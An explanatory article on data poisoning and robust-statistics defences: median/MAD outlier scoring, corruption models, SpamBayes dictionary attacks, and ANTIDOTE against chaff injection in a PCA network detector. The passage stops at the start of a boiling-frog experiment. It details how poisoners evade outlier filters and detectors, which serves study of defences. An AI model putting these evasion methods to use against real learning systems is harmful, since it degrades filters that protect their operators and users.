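# Robust statistics and boosting as defences against data poisoning

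## Data poisoning and what it means for a learner to be robust

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data. The attacker adds, alters or relabels training samples so that the trained model misbehaves, and can do this without breaking into the system that trains it. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for detecting network worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

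Defences against data poisoning draw on two older ideas. Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, replaces averages with quantities such as the median, which a few extreme values cannot move far. Boosting, from the 1990s, combines many crude models into one accurate one. How far either helps depends on who corrupts the data, how much of it they control and what they know about the defence.

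### How training data become an attack surface

Conventional computer security uses firewalls and passwords to keep outsiders away from the system. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who build datasets often accept data from outsiders, either by collecting it from anonymous sources on the web or by letting users send samples directly to a chatbot or spam filter that learns from them.

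The spam filter is the classic case. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. They assumed that an organisation retrains it every week or so on the mail its staff receive. SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score computed from four counts:

P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

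Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. The filter smooths the word scores, then combines those of a message's most significant words into a number between 0 and 1. It passes the message if this number is at most 0.15, calls it spam if the number is above 0.9, and marks it "unsure" in between.

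The attacker sends emails full of ordinary English words. These emails are spam, so they enter the training set correctly labelled, without any tampering. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 emails of each kind, and some harmless word occurs in 20 of the legitimate ones and 2 of the spam. Its spam score is 2/22, or 0.09. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises the score to 0.83. An attack email that contains a whole dictionary (Nelson and colleagues used one of 98,568 words) raises the scores of most of the vocabulary at once. In their experiments, adding 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter so unreliable that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on.

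That is a contamination fraction (written ε, the share of the training data that the poisoner controls) of about 1%. But the attack emails were very long. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the dictionary version contained seven times as many words as all the original mail. The contamination fraction was therefore 2% of messages but close to 88% of words, so any figure for ε needs its unit.

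Such attacks have happened outside the laboratory, though Vassilev and colleagues think they are hard to carry out there because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its filter. Someone caused VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting near-copies of it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its release in 2016, after Twitter users had taught it to be offensive. All three systems kept learning from whatever data they received. Attack detectors in industrial plants have the same weakness because operators retrain them on recent sensor readings to keep up with slow drift in the plant. An attacker can feed in a corrupted sensor's signals before the real attack, which then looks normal.

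### What the poisoner wants and what the poisoner controls

The NIST taxonomy separates poisoning attacks by their aim. *Availability poisoning* lowers overall accuracy until the model is useless, as the dictionary emails did. *Targeted poisoning* changes the prediction on only a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues also tested a similar attack, in which a contractor who wants to hide a rival's bid sends the victim spam full of the rival's company name, products and employees. When the attacker had good information about the target email, the attack kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time. *Backdoor poisoning* adds a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The trained network then assigned any image with the patch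 to that class. A backdoor attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the input at the time of use.

The attacker's aim largely determines how visible the attack is. Availability poisoning shows up in any routine accuracy check, but a model with a backdoor, or with one poisoned target, can score as well as a clean model on ordinary test data.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. Some control only the labels, which they flip. Others control the features (the measured content of a sample, such as the pixels of an image) but not the labels, a restriction that Vassilev and colleagues call a label limit. For instance, someone who writes malware can submit any file to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus engines assign its label. Attacks under this restriction are called clean-label poisoning.

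The number of samples an attacker controls also matters. NIST does not list it separately among attacker capabilities, but in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) record it for every attack as a percentage of the training set. An attacker can make up for lacking one kind of control by having more of another. For example, clean-label attacks that ruin a deep network's overall accuracy have had to alter a large part of the training set. Cinà and colleagues doubt that many attackers could do this when the data come from many different users.

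### Models of corruption, from weak to strong

A proof that some method resists poisoning has to state exactly what the poisoner may do. The standard models form a ladder.

*Random label noise* is the weakest form of corruption and involves no adversary. Each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half, and the features are unchanged. *Massart noise* lets the flipping probability vary from sample to sample, as long as it never exceeds some η below one half. An adversary can therefore leave the easy samples alone and concentrate the noise where the classes are hard to tell apart.

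*Huber's contamination model*, from 1964, allows more than flipped labels. The learner receives draws from a mixture

P = (1 − ε)X + εN

where X is the clean distribution and N is any distribution the adversary likes. With labelled data, a draw from N is an entire sample, features and label together. Both kinds of label noise are special cases. To imitate Massart noise with flipping probability η(x) at point x, set ε = η and let N draw a clean sample and flip its label with probability η(x)/η.

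In Huber's model, the bad samples are independent draws from one distribution. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines *malicious noise*, which drops that condition. Each sample has probability η of coming under the adversary's control, and the adversary can replace those samples with anything, so it can coordinate the replacements. Chance still decides which samples it controls. Under *nasty noise*, the adversary reads the complete dataset before choosing which samples to replace, so it can remove the ones that would have exposed the corruption. Statisticians study the same adversary, without labels, under the name of strong contamination.

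Whether the top rung is really harder than the one beneath it depends on the problem. If a learner has to cope with every possible distribution of the data, Blanc and colleagues prove that an efficient method for malicious noise can be turned into an efficient one for nasty noise at the same rate, with a modest increase in error. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the noise rates that efficient learners tolerate under the two models can differ by any factor one cares to name. (That result rests on a standard cryptographic assumption.)

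Given enough data, many efficient learning algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy under random label noise at any fixed rate below one half. Under malicious or nasty noise, this is impossible for nearly all learning problems, however much data is available. At noise rate η, the best error a deterministic rule can guarantee for these problems is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. With a tenth of the samples corrupted, these errors are about 11% and 20%.

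### Breakdown point and influence

A learner is robust to data poisoning if a limited amount of corruption can do only limited harm. Two measures make this precise, and a plain average illustrates both.

The values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and a median of 12. Changing the 14 to 1,014 raises the mean to 212 but leaves the median at 12. A change of c in one of n values moves the mean by c/n, so a poisoner who controls a single sample can put the mean anywhere.

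The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For an estimate T computed from a dataset X of n values,

ε* = (1/n) · min{ m : sup |T(X′) − T(X)| = ∞ }

where the supremum runs over all datasets X′ that differ from X in at most m values. For the mean this is 1/n. For the median it is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, so in the example above the poisoner would need three of the five values. Some authors, among them Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, count the largest share that an estimate survives instead, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 0. In large samples the two conventions agree: nothing for the mean, one half for the median.

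The breakdown point describes catastrophe. *Influence* describes what one sample does to an estimate in the ordinary course of things. Let F be the distribution of the data, and mix in a tiny share t of a point mass at x, written Δₓ. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate moves:

IF(x; T, F) = lim_{t→0} [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

The influence function of the mean at a point x equals x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median it is +1/(2f) or −1/(2f), depending on which side of the median x lies, where f is the density of the data at the median. With standard normal data this is about 1.25 in either direction, so a sample at 1,000 shifts the median no more than a sample at 1. Influence can also be defined for a trained model, as the change in the model when someone adds or alters one training sample.

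Poisoning can still shift a robust estimate. If the clean data are normal and the poisoner puts a share ε of the data far out on one side, the median shifts by Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. That is 0.14 for ε = 10% and 0.97 for ε = 40%. Loh shows that no estimator that moves along with the data when they all shift by the same amount has a smaller worst-case shift. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* why collecting more data does not remove this shift. If two normal distributions have means that differ by a small multiple of ε, the adversary can choose the noise for each so that the two contaminated mixtures are identical, and then nobody can tell which mean is the true one.

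### Three jobs for a defence

Some defences, called filters, try to remove suspect samples before or during training, a practice also known as data sanitisation. One filter from Nelson and colleagues measures how each email affects a spam classifier's performance and excludes those that markedly reduce it. Another common kind flags values that lie too many median absolute deviations (MADs, a measure of spread) from the median.

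A defence can also leave the data unchanged and limit how much any one sample can affect the model, so the defender doesn't need to know which samples are bad. When estimating a single number, the defender can do this by replacing the mean with the median. For whole models, the defender can train an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions are combined, for example by vote. If each model sees a separate part of the data, a few poisoned samples can affect only a few votes. Boosting builds an ensemble from *weak learners*, simple models that do only somewhat better than chance. It trains them in sequence, and each concentrates on the samples that earlier ones got wrong, which may well include poisoned ones. Whether boosting limits or increases a poisoned sample's influence depends on the variant.

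The remaining job is to monitor the trained model. The simplest method is to measure accuracy on trusted data after each retraining run, which catches availability poisoning but can miss a backdoor completely. Other methods search the model's internals for signs of tampering or try to reconstruct the trigger. Cinà and colleagues also list methods that screen inputs when the model is in use and methods that repair a model known to be compromised.

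### Why accidents are an easier test than opponents

Accidental errors occur independently of the defence. A dropped decimal point produces a value ten times too large, and a filter that discards everything more than three standard deviations from the mean will usually remove it. Smaller errors get through, but they tend to fall on both sides of the true value and partly cancel.

A poisoner can get past an outlier filter by placing every bad sample on the same side, just inside the cut-off. Suppose the clean data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cut-off is 3, and the poisoner places 10% of the samples at 2.9. The filter removes none of the bad samples, and the mean moves by 0.29, whereas the median would move by 0.14. The filter does even worse if the defender computes the cut-off from the poisoned data, because the bad samples inflate the estimate of spread and make one another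 harder to detect, an effect statisticians call masking.

A poisoner who knows the defence and chooses the poison accordingly is an *adaptive poisoner*. (In the theory of corruption models, "adaptive" usually means that the adversary sees the clean samples before acting.) Huber's model already allows for a poisoner who knows the defence. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines the model so that the noise distribution may depend on the algorithm that will process the data. A guarantee proved in that model therefore holds against a poisoner who has read the defender's code, so long as the poison stays within the assumed share and the poisoner cannot pick which clean samples to remove. Most defences for widely used models have no such proof. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as largely empirical, adopted because they appear to work. Such a defence has to be tested against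 attackers who know how it works before anyone can judge how effective it is.

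## How the median and the median absolute deviation flag outlying data

The usual way to look for outliers is to flag any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Leys, Ley, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting outliers*, found that this was still common practice among researchers and recommended the median and the median absolute deviation instead.

As an example of masking, suppose seven clean values are 9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.4, and a poisoner adds three values of 14. The ten values have a mean of 11.2 and a standard deviation of 1.94, so each poisoned value scores (14 − 11.2)/1.94 = 1.44, well below the cutoff of three. Against the seven clean values alone, which have a mean of 10.0 and a standard deviation of 0.26, it would score about 15.

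Moving the poison further out doesn't expose it. If a share ε of n values all sit at one point, none of them can score more than

√[ ((1 − ε)/ε) · ((n − 1)/n) ]

however distant that point is. For three values out of ten, the ceiling is 1.45. For a single value out of ten it is 2.85, and Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a guide for quality-control engineers, use this limit to argue against the rule in small samples. Large samples are no safer if the poison is plentiful. At ε = 10% the ceiling approaches 3 but never reaches it, so a poisoner who controls a tenth of the data and puts it all in one place always passes.

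### The robust score, step by step

The remedy keeps the idea of the score and replaces both of its ingredients. For one numerical feature, the procedure is as follows.

1. Find the median. With ten values this is the average of the fifth and sixth in order of size, here 10.1 and 10.2, which gives 10.15.
2. Take each value's distance from the median, ignoring the sign. In order of size the distances are 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 0.55 and three times 3.85.
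3. Take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD), here 0.30.
4. Multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which gives 0.445.
5. Divide each value's distance from the median by the result. This is the robust score.
6. Flag every value whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

As a formula,

robust score = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The poisoned values now score 3.85/0.445 = 8.7. Among the clean values, 9.6 has the highest score, at 1.2. Iglewicz and Hoaglin call the signed version of this score the modified z-score. They multiply by 0.6745 instead of dividing by 1.4826, which is equivalent.

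The factor 1.4826 converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation σ, assuming the clean data are normal. The median of a normal distribution equals its mean μ, so its MAD is the distance q for which half of the data lie between μ − q and μ + q. By symmetry, a quarter of the data lie above μ + q, so μ + q is the upper quartile, which in a normal distribution is 0.6745 standard deviations above the mean. Hence q = 0.6745σ, and σ = q/0.6745 = 1.4826q.

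Some software leaves out the scaling factor, and Rousseeuw (2019), in his course *Robust Statistics*, tells users to check for this. A threshold of 3.5 on the unscaled ratio is equivalent to a robust score of only 2.36, which flags 1.8% of clean, normally distributed values instead of the expected 0.05%.

### Where to put the threshold

The most widely quoted threshold, 3.5, comes from Iglewicz and Hoaglin. They simulated 10,000 clean normal samples of each of three sizes to find the thresholds that would produce given rates of false flags. For a 10% rate, the thresholds were 3.41 with ten values per sample, 3.26 with twenty and 3.22 with forty. For a 5% rate, they were 4.19, 3.78 and 3.60. These rates only make sense as shares of samples that contain at least one false flag, although Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe them as shares of observations, because a single normal value lies more than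 3.5 standard deviations from the mean only about once in 2,150 draws. So at 3.5, between 5% and 10% of clean samples of these sizes will have at least one value flagged.

That suits an engineer looking over a few dozen measurements. A training set may hold millions of values, so the share of clean values flagged matters more. With normal data and a well-estimated MAD, a threshold of 3.5 flags about 465 clean values in every million, while a threshold of 2 flags about 45,500, or 4.6%. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) uses 2.5, which flags 1.2%. *Identifying Outliers using MAD* (Real Statistics) uses 2.5 and 3, and calls a multiplier of about 2 "quite low".

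A threshold of 2 can still be reasonable if a flag only prompts someone to look closer. Iglewicz and Hoaglin call for a formal, conservative rule for discarding data but accept a far looser one for deciding what to investigate. But if a defender computes one score for each of ten clean classes, a threshold of 2 has about a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even assuming the median and the MAD are known exactly.

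### Why both statistics hold out until half the data are bad

If fewer than half of the values are poisoned, the median always lies between the smallest and largest clean values, because there aren't enough poisoned values to push the middle of the ordered list past either end of that range. The poisoner can still shift the median within the range. If half or more of the values are poisoned, the poisoner can make the median very large by making all the poisoned values very large.

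The median can withstand poisoning of any fraction of the data below one half. No other estimate of the centre can do better if it shifts by the same amount as the data when every point is shifted equally. Suppose half of the data are clean and the poisoner makes the other half an exact copy, shifted by a huge distance b. Nobody can tell which half is the copy, so an estimate that stays near the first half is off by about b if the second half is the clean one.

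The MAD can fail in two ways, which Rousseeuw calls explosion and implosion. In explosion, the poisoner makes the MAD arbitrarily large, so that nothing looks outlying. This can't happen while most of the values are clean, because the median then lies within the clean range and most values are no further from it than the width of that range. In the example, the clean values run from 9.6 to 10.4, so the MAD can't exceed 0.8 while they outnumber the poison. In implosion, the MAD shrinks to zero, so that everything looks outlying. If no two clean values are equal, this also requires the poisoner to control about half of the data and to place all of it at a single point.

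### Bounded is not the same as unmoved

The median and the median absolute deviation both drift in the poisoner's favour well before the breakdown point. The table keeps the seven clean values and varies the number of values at 14.

| Poisoned values | Share of data | Median | MAD | Robust score of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 13% | 10.05 | 0.20 | 13.3 |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 10.15 | 0.30 | 8.7 |
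| 5 of 12 | 42% | 10.30 | 0.60 | 4.2 |
| 6 of 13 | 46% | 10.40 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 8 of 15 | 53% | 14.00 | 0 | undefined |

With six poisoned values, neither statistic has broken down, but the poisoned values now score below the 3.5 threshold. With eight, the poisoned values are the majority, so the median is 14, the MAD is zero, and the rule flags all seven clean values.

For normal data, the median shifts most when the whole poisoned share ε lies far out on one side. Everything below the new median m is then clean and makes up half of all the data, so (1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, with m measured in standard deviations from the true centre. The worst shift is therefore Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, or 0.57 at ε = 30%. In the ten-value example the median moved from 10.0 to 10.15, which is also 0.57 of the clean standard deviation, though with so few values the close match is partly luck.

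One-sided poison also increases the MAD. For standard normal data, the scaled MAD rises from 1 to 1.14 at ε = 10%, and to 2.88 at 40%. The shifts in the median and the MAD together raise the cut-off. A threshold of 3.5 should flag any point more than 3.5 standard deviations above the true centre, but it flags only points beyond 4.1 standard deviations at ε = 10%, and beyond 11 at 40%. A poisoner who knows the threshold can always stay within it, and heavy contamination lets them place points much further from the centre.

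### What robustness costs on clean data

The median and the MAD use less of the information in clean data than the mean and the standard deviation do. Statisticians measure this loss by *efficiency*, the variance of the best estimate divided by the variance of the estimate being used. For large samples from a normal distribution, the median has an efficiency of 2/π, or about 64%, so a median of 157 values is about as precise as a mean of 100. The MAD has an efficiency of only 37%, so it needs about 270 values to match a standard deviation computed from 100.

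The MAD's lower efficiency on clean data is easy to justify once some of the data are bad. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that for samples of 20 from clean normal data, the MAD had an efficiency of 35%, compared with 100% for the ordinary standard deviation. When one of the 20 values came from a distribution with ten times the standard deviation, the MAD's efficiency was 41% and the ordinary standard deviation's was 11%.

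An imprecise MAD puts the defender's threshold in the wrong place. The scaled MAD typically misses the true standard deviation by around a third with ten clean values and by about 4% with 1,000. It is also biased in small samples, and *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses simulations to measure that bias. Imprecision therefore matters when the defender compares a handful of classes, sensors or contributors, but hardly at all in a large training set. The median of 100,000 clean normal values has a sampling error of about 0.004 standard deviations, while poisoning a tenth of the data could shift it by 0.14 standard deviations.

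Rousseeuw and Croux proposed two replacements for the MAD in 1993, both with the same 50% breakdown point. The first, Sₙ, takes the median distance from each value to the others, then the median of those medians:

Sₙ = 1.1926 · medianᵢ ( medianⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| )

The second, Qₙ, lists the distances between all pairs of values and picks one roughly a quarter of the way up the list:

Qₙ = 2.219 · { |xᵢ − xⱼ| : i < j }₍ₖ₎, with k = h(h − 1)/2 and h = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1

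where the subscript (k) stands for the k-th smallest distance. As with the MAD, the constants convert the results into estimates of σ for normal data. Neither formula uses a central value, whereas the MAD measures spread equally on both sides of the median. *Finite-sample Rousseeuw-Croux scale estimators* gives their efficiencies as 58% for Sₙ and 82% for Qₙ, with the warning that both are noticeably lower in small samples. Comparing all pairs sounds slow, but a good algorithm computes Qₙ in time proportional to n log n.

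That record probably makes Qₙ the best choice for data with a few accidental errors, but poisoning shifts the balance towards the MAD. According to Rousseeuw, the largest influence that one sample can have on the estimate, for standard normal data, is 1.17 for the scaled MAD and 2.07 for Qₙ. A far-out sample can therefore inflate Qₙ nearly twice as much, which is what a poisoner wants. In the ten-value example, before any small-sample correction, the estimated spread is 0.44 with the scaled MAD, 0.48 with Sₙ and 0.67 with Qₙ, giving the poison scores of 8.7, 8.1 and 5.8. All three estimators flag the poison, but the MAD does so by the widest margin. The documentation of robustbase, a package for the statistical language R, also calls the MAD the "most robust" of the three.

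### Honest data that the rule gets wrong

When more than half of the values are equal, the median is that common value and the MAD is zero, because most distances from the median are zero. Every other value then gets an infinite score, however close it is to the median. *Public Policymaking for International Agricultural Trade* (2021) describes this behaviour in a screening system for trade data, and *New methods for SVM feature selection* (2019) reports that a MAD-based rule did badly on features that were mostly zeros or constant. Word counts in a spam filter are also mostly zeros. If a harmless word occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails, the rule flags all 20. Switching to Sₙ or Qₙ doesn't help, because they are zero in the same situation. The defender has to treat such features separately, for example by setting a minimum for the MAD.

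Ties also undermine the breakdown guarantee, which Rousseeuw states only for data that meet a mild condition, such as having no ties. Suppose that 45% of the honest values of some feature are zero and the rest are positive. If a poisoner adds zeros that make up a little over 9% of the combined data, more than half of all the values are zero. The MAD then falls to zero, and the filter starts to throw out honest samples.

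Skewed data cause a different problem, because legitimate values in the long tail can get high scores. An online course chapter on robust statistics reprints 19 timings from a self-awareness study, which range from 77 to 2,611. The median is 262 and the MAD 114, so the two longest timings, 1,310 and 2,611, have robust scores of 6.2 and 13.9. A threshold of 3.5 flags both, though nothing suggests that either is an error. If the defender takes logarithms first, the scores fall to 2.2 and 3.2, and neither is flagged. For an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the same threshold flags 4.1% of clean values, almost ninety times the rate for normal data, and all of them are on the long side.

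*An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which deals with battery data, warns that the scaling constant 1.4826 can mislead when the data are not normal. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) cites a suggestion by Leys and colleagues to use 1/Q(0.75) instead, where Q(0.75) is the upper quartile of whatever distribution the user assumes. Changing the constant widens or narrows the accepted range but leaves it symmetric around the median, so it can't account for skew. Rousseeuw describes an adjusted boxplot that does, by setting the limits at unequal distances from the quartiles according to a robust measure of skewness called the medcouple. However, the medcouple has a breakdown point of only 25%, so the adjusted boxplot tolerates half as much contamination as the median and median absolute deviation.

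When data form several clusters, the rule can both flag honest values and miss outliers. If 70% of the honest values lie around 0 and 30% around 10, each group with a standard deviation of 1, the centre of the smaller group has a robust score of about 5, and the rule flags nearly all of that group. If the split is even, the median falls in the gap between the groups, at about 5, and the MAD is also about 5. A value of 5 then scores 0, although no honest value lies there, and a value of 30 scores only 3.4.

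The first of these cases is hard to distinguish from an attack. The ten values in the opening example could be seven readings from one machine and three from another, and the arithmetic would be the same. Rousseeuw makes a similar point about ten incomes, one of which is enormous. That income may be an outlier, or all ten may come from one long-tailed distribution, and only a much larger sample could show which. A filter that deletes whatever it flags will remove small legitimate groups along with the poison, so the model will be trained on few or no examples of them.

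Iglewicz and Hoaglin advise recording every outlier, looking for its cause, and keeping it in the analysis unless the cause is a clear error. They wrote for engineers whose bad readings came from faulty instruments and recording mistakes, and who could go back and check. A defender who follows this advice with data from anonymous contributors will often find no cause for a poisoned point and so will keep it.

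## A network anomaly detector rebuilt on the median and MAD

The robust score handles one column of numbers, but a detector that watches a whole network tracks dozens of measurements at once. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned an existing detector of this kind, then rebuilt it on the median and the MAD and named the new version ANTIDOTE. Nelson (2010) describes the study in full in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*.

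### The original detector

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the original detector in 2004 for backbone networks, which carry traffic over long distances between access points. Its main purpose is to catch sudden surges, such as those from denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a victim with traffic. Ideally, the operator would watch each flow, meaning all the traffic that enters at one access point and leaves at another, but the operator can easily measure only the total volume on each link, and a link carries many flows. If Q holds the traffic of every flow in every time window, and R records which flows use which links (1 for yes, 0 for no), then the link measurements are X = QRᵀ.

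A surge in one flow can be hard to see on a busy link. But the links' volumes rise and fall together over the day and the week, so a few patterns describe most of the normal variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds those patterns. It subtracts the mean from the data and finds the direction (a weighted combination of links) along which the data have the largest variance. Each later direction has the largest variance of those at right angles to all the earlier ones. In Abilene, the network that Nelson used, four directions capture most of the variance in 54 link measurements.

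The detector splits each new measurement x into a part that the chosen directions can reproduce and a remainder, the residual. It raises an alarm if

‖(I − P)(x − c)‖² > threshold

where c is the centre of the training data, P is the projection onto the chosen directions and I is the identity matrix. Normal traffic leaves a small residual. A surge in a single flow doesn't follow the usual patterns, so most of it ends up in the residual. Lakhina and colleagues set the threshold with the Q-statistic, a formula that assumes normally distributed residuals. Because traffic patterns drift, Nelson assumes that the operator retrains the detector every week.

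### How added traffic bends the model

The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack along one flow and sends useless traffic, called chaff, along it during the training week. The chaff makes the flow vary so much that PCA includes the flow's direction among the normal patterns, so the later attack leaves little residual. In Nelson's threat model, the attacker controls one entry point and can add traffic there, but can't delay or remove other people's traffic or falsify the volume reports.

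Suppose traffic has two independent patterns, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and the detector keeps one of them as normal. PCA keeps the first because its variance is 9, while the second's is 1. A surge of 12 units along the second pattern therefore falls entirely in the residual. Now the attacker adds 10 units of chaff along the second pattern in a randomly chosen tenth of the time windows. This adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 to that pattern's variance, making it 10. PCA now keeps the second pattern and drops the first, so the same surge leaves no residual.

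Nelson compared three attackers. The uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random moments. The locally informed attacker can see the traffic x on the entry link and adds

(max{0, x − α})^θ

where α is typically the mean and θ sets the strength of the attack. This stretches the existing peaks. The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can inject chaff anywhere. No real attacker could do this, and Nelson included the case to find the limits of the method.

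Working out the best possible chaff for the globally informed attacker is too hard to do exactly, so Nelson solved a simplified problem:

maximise ‖(X + A)R_q‖ subject to a limit on the total chaff

where A is the chaff and R_q marks the links that the target flow q uses. The solution puts all the chaff on the target flow, even though the attacker could use any other. Knowing the whole network therefore only helps the attacker decide how much to send at each moment.

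Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) report in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that the operator can't fix this by setting PCA to keep more directions. PCA still keeps the directions that the chaff has stretched.

### The repair

ANTIDOTE replaces the mean, the variance and the threshold. For the centre it uses the spatial median, the point μ with the smallest total distance to the data:

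c = argmin over μ of Σₜ ‖xₜ − μ‖

With a single measurement this is the ordinary median, and here too a distant sample pulls no harder than a nearby one.

ANTIDOTE chooses its directions with PCA-Grid, which Croux and colleagues published in 2007. PCA-Grid looks for the direction along which the data have the largest MAD, scaled by the usual 1.4826. In the example above, the first pattern has a scaled MAD of 3. Chaff in a tenth of the windows raises the second pattern's scaled MAD from 1 to only 1.14. Among all combinations of the two patterns, the direction with the largest scaled MAD is about 12 degrees from the first pattern, so roughly 98% of the surge remains in the residual.

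A standard matrix calculation gives the directions of largest variance, but no such shortcut exists for the MAD, so PCA-Grid has to search:

1. Start with the direction of a single link as the current best, ŵ.
2. Mix ŵ with the direction e of one link, using w(φ) = cos φ · ŵ + sin φ · e, and try evenly spaced angles φ between −90° and 90°. Keep whichever mixture gives the largest scaled MAD.
3. Do the same for every other link in turn.
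4. Halve the range of angles and go through all the links again, for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Remove the resulting direction from the data and start again to find the next one.

The search only approximates the best direction. The robustness comes from the MAD. Li and Chen showed in 1985 that an estimator of this type has the same breakdown point as the measure of spread it maximises, which is one half for the MAD. Nelson tried several robust methods of this type and found PCA-Grid the most resistant to his attacks.

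The threshold needed changing because the residuals had longer tails than a normal distribution. Nelson fitted a Laplace distribution to the squared residuals instead. Its density is exp(−|x − c|/b)/(2b), with centre c and scale b. Half of the distribution lies within b · ln 2 of the centre, so the MAD equals b · ln 2, and

b = MAD / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × MAD

To flag a share β of clean windows, the operator sets the threshold at

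median + b · ln(1/(2β))

For β = 0.1%, this is 9.0 MADs above the median. A normal distribution fitted with the same two statistics would put it at 4.6 MADs.

Nelson gives the scale differently, as MAD/(√2 · P⁻¹(0.75)), where P⁻¹(0.75) is the upper quartile of the standard Laplace distribution. This equals MAD/ln 2 if "standard" means a variance of 1. But his quantile formula, which is also missing a minus sign, uses b = 1, which makes the upper quartile ln 2. Combining the two formulas gives a scale that is too small by a factor of √2, so a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of clean windows would flag about 0.6%.

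Even with the right scale, the Laplace fit is a practical choice more than a principled one, because a Laplace distribution is symmetric and squared residuals can't be negative. Nelson justifies it by its results. The Laplace threshold nearly matched the Q-statistic threshold on residuals from ordinary PCA, but on residuals from PCA-Grid, the Q-statistic threshold was so low that it would have flagged too much normal traffic.

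### One week of poisoning

Abilene had 12 access points and therefore 144 flows, counting those that enter and leave at the same point. The data run from March to September 2004, with 2,016 five-minute windows a week. Nelson trained the detectors on one week in August and tested them on the next. He chose these weeks because the original detector missed the fewest attacks in them, so the choice, if anything, favours PCA.

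To simulate an attack, Nelson replaced a flow's volume in one window with a fixed large value. He did this for every flow in every window of the test week, a total of 290,304 simulated attacks, and counted how many each detector missed. He poisoned each flow in a separate trial. To count false alarms, he used only the windows in which a flow's traffic stayed close to a smoothed forecast, because the traffic might contain real anomalies.

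Without poisoning, the original detector missed 3.67% of the attacks. It was weakest on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, whose directions already lay close to the normal patterns. When the locally informed attacker raised the mean traffic on the target flow's links by 10%, the share of missed attacks rose to 28%. The globally informed attacker raised it to 38% with the same amount of chaff, and to over 90% with about 30%. Accounts of the work differ slightly on the size of the effect. The 2008 paper gives 24% for the local attack, and Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* reports a sevenfold increase.

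ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attacks as the original PCA detector at each level of chaff. Where PCA missed 28% of attacks, ANTIDOTE still missed about 14%, or one in seven. On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed only slightly worse than PCA.

Nelson also compared the detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a larger residual than a randomly chosen normal window. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. ANTIDOTE overtook PCA once the chaff reached 5%, and at 20% PCA scored close to 0.5. With 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE scored higher on most of the 144 flows, and where PCA scored higher, both were close to 1. Because this measure doesn't depend on the operator's threshold, the gain must come from the new centre and directions.

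The 10% in these results is an increase in traffic volume, not the contamination fraction. The locally informed attacker adds chaff whenever the entry link is busier than average, which could be in nearly half of all windows. The fraction of contaminated windows would then be close to the MAD's breakdown point, so the breakdown guarantee offers little reassurance. ANTIDOTE probably held up because the chaff was small in most of those windows.

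### Boiling the frog

Adding a lot of chaff in one week may attract attention, so an attacker can instead start with a little and add more each week. Each retrained detector then treats the previous week's chaff as normal. Nelson calls this boiling-frog poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heating water.

In the tests, the operator retrains the detector each week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding every window that the current detector flagged. The attacker increases the average traffic on the target flow's links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week.

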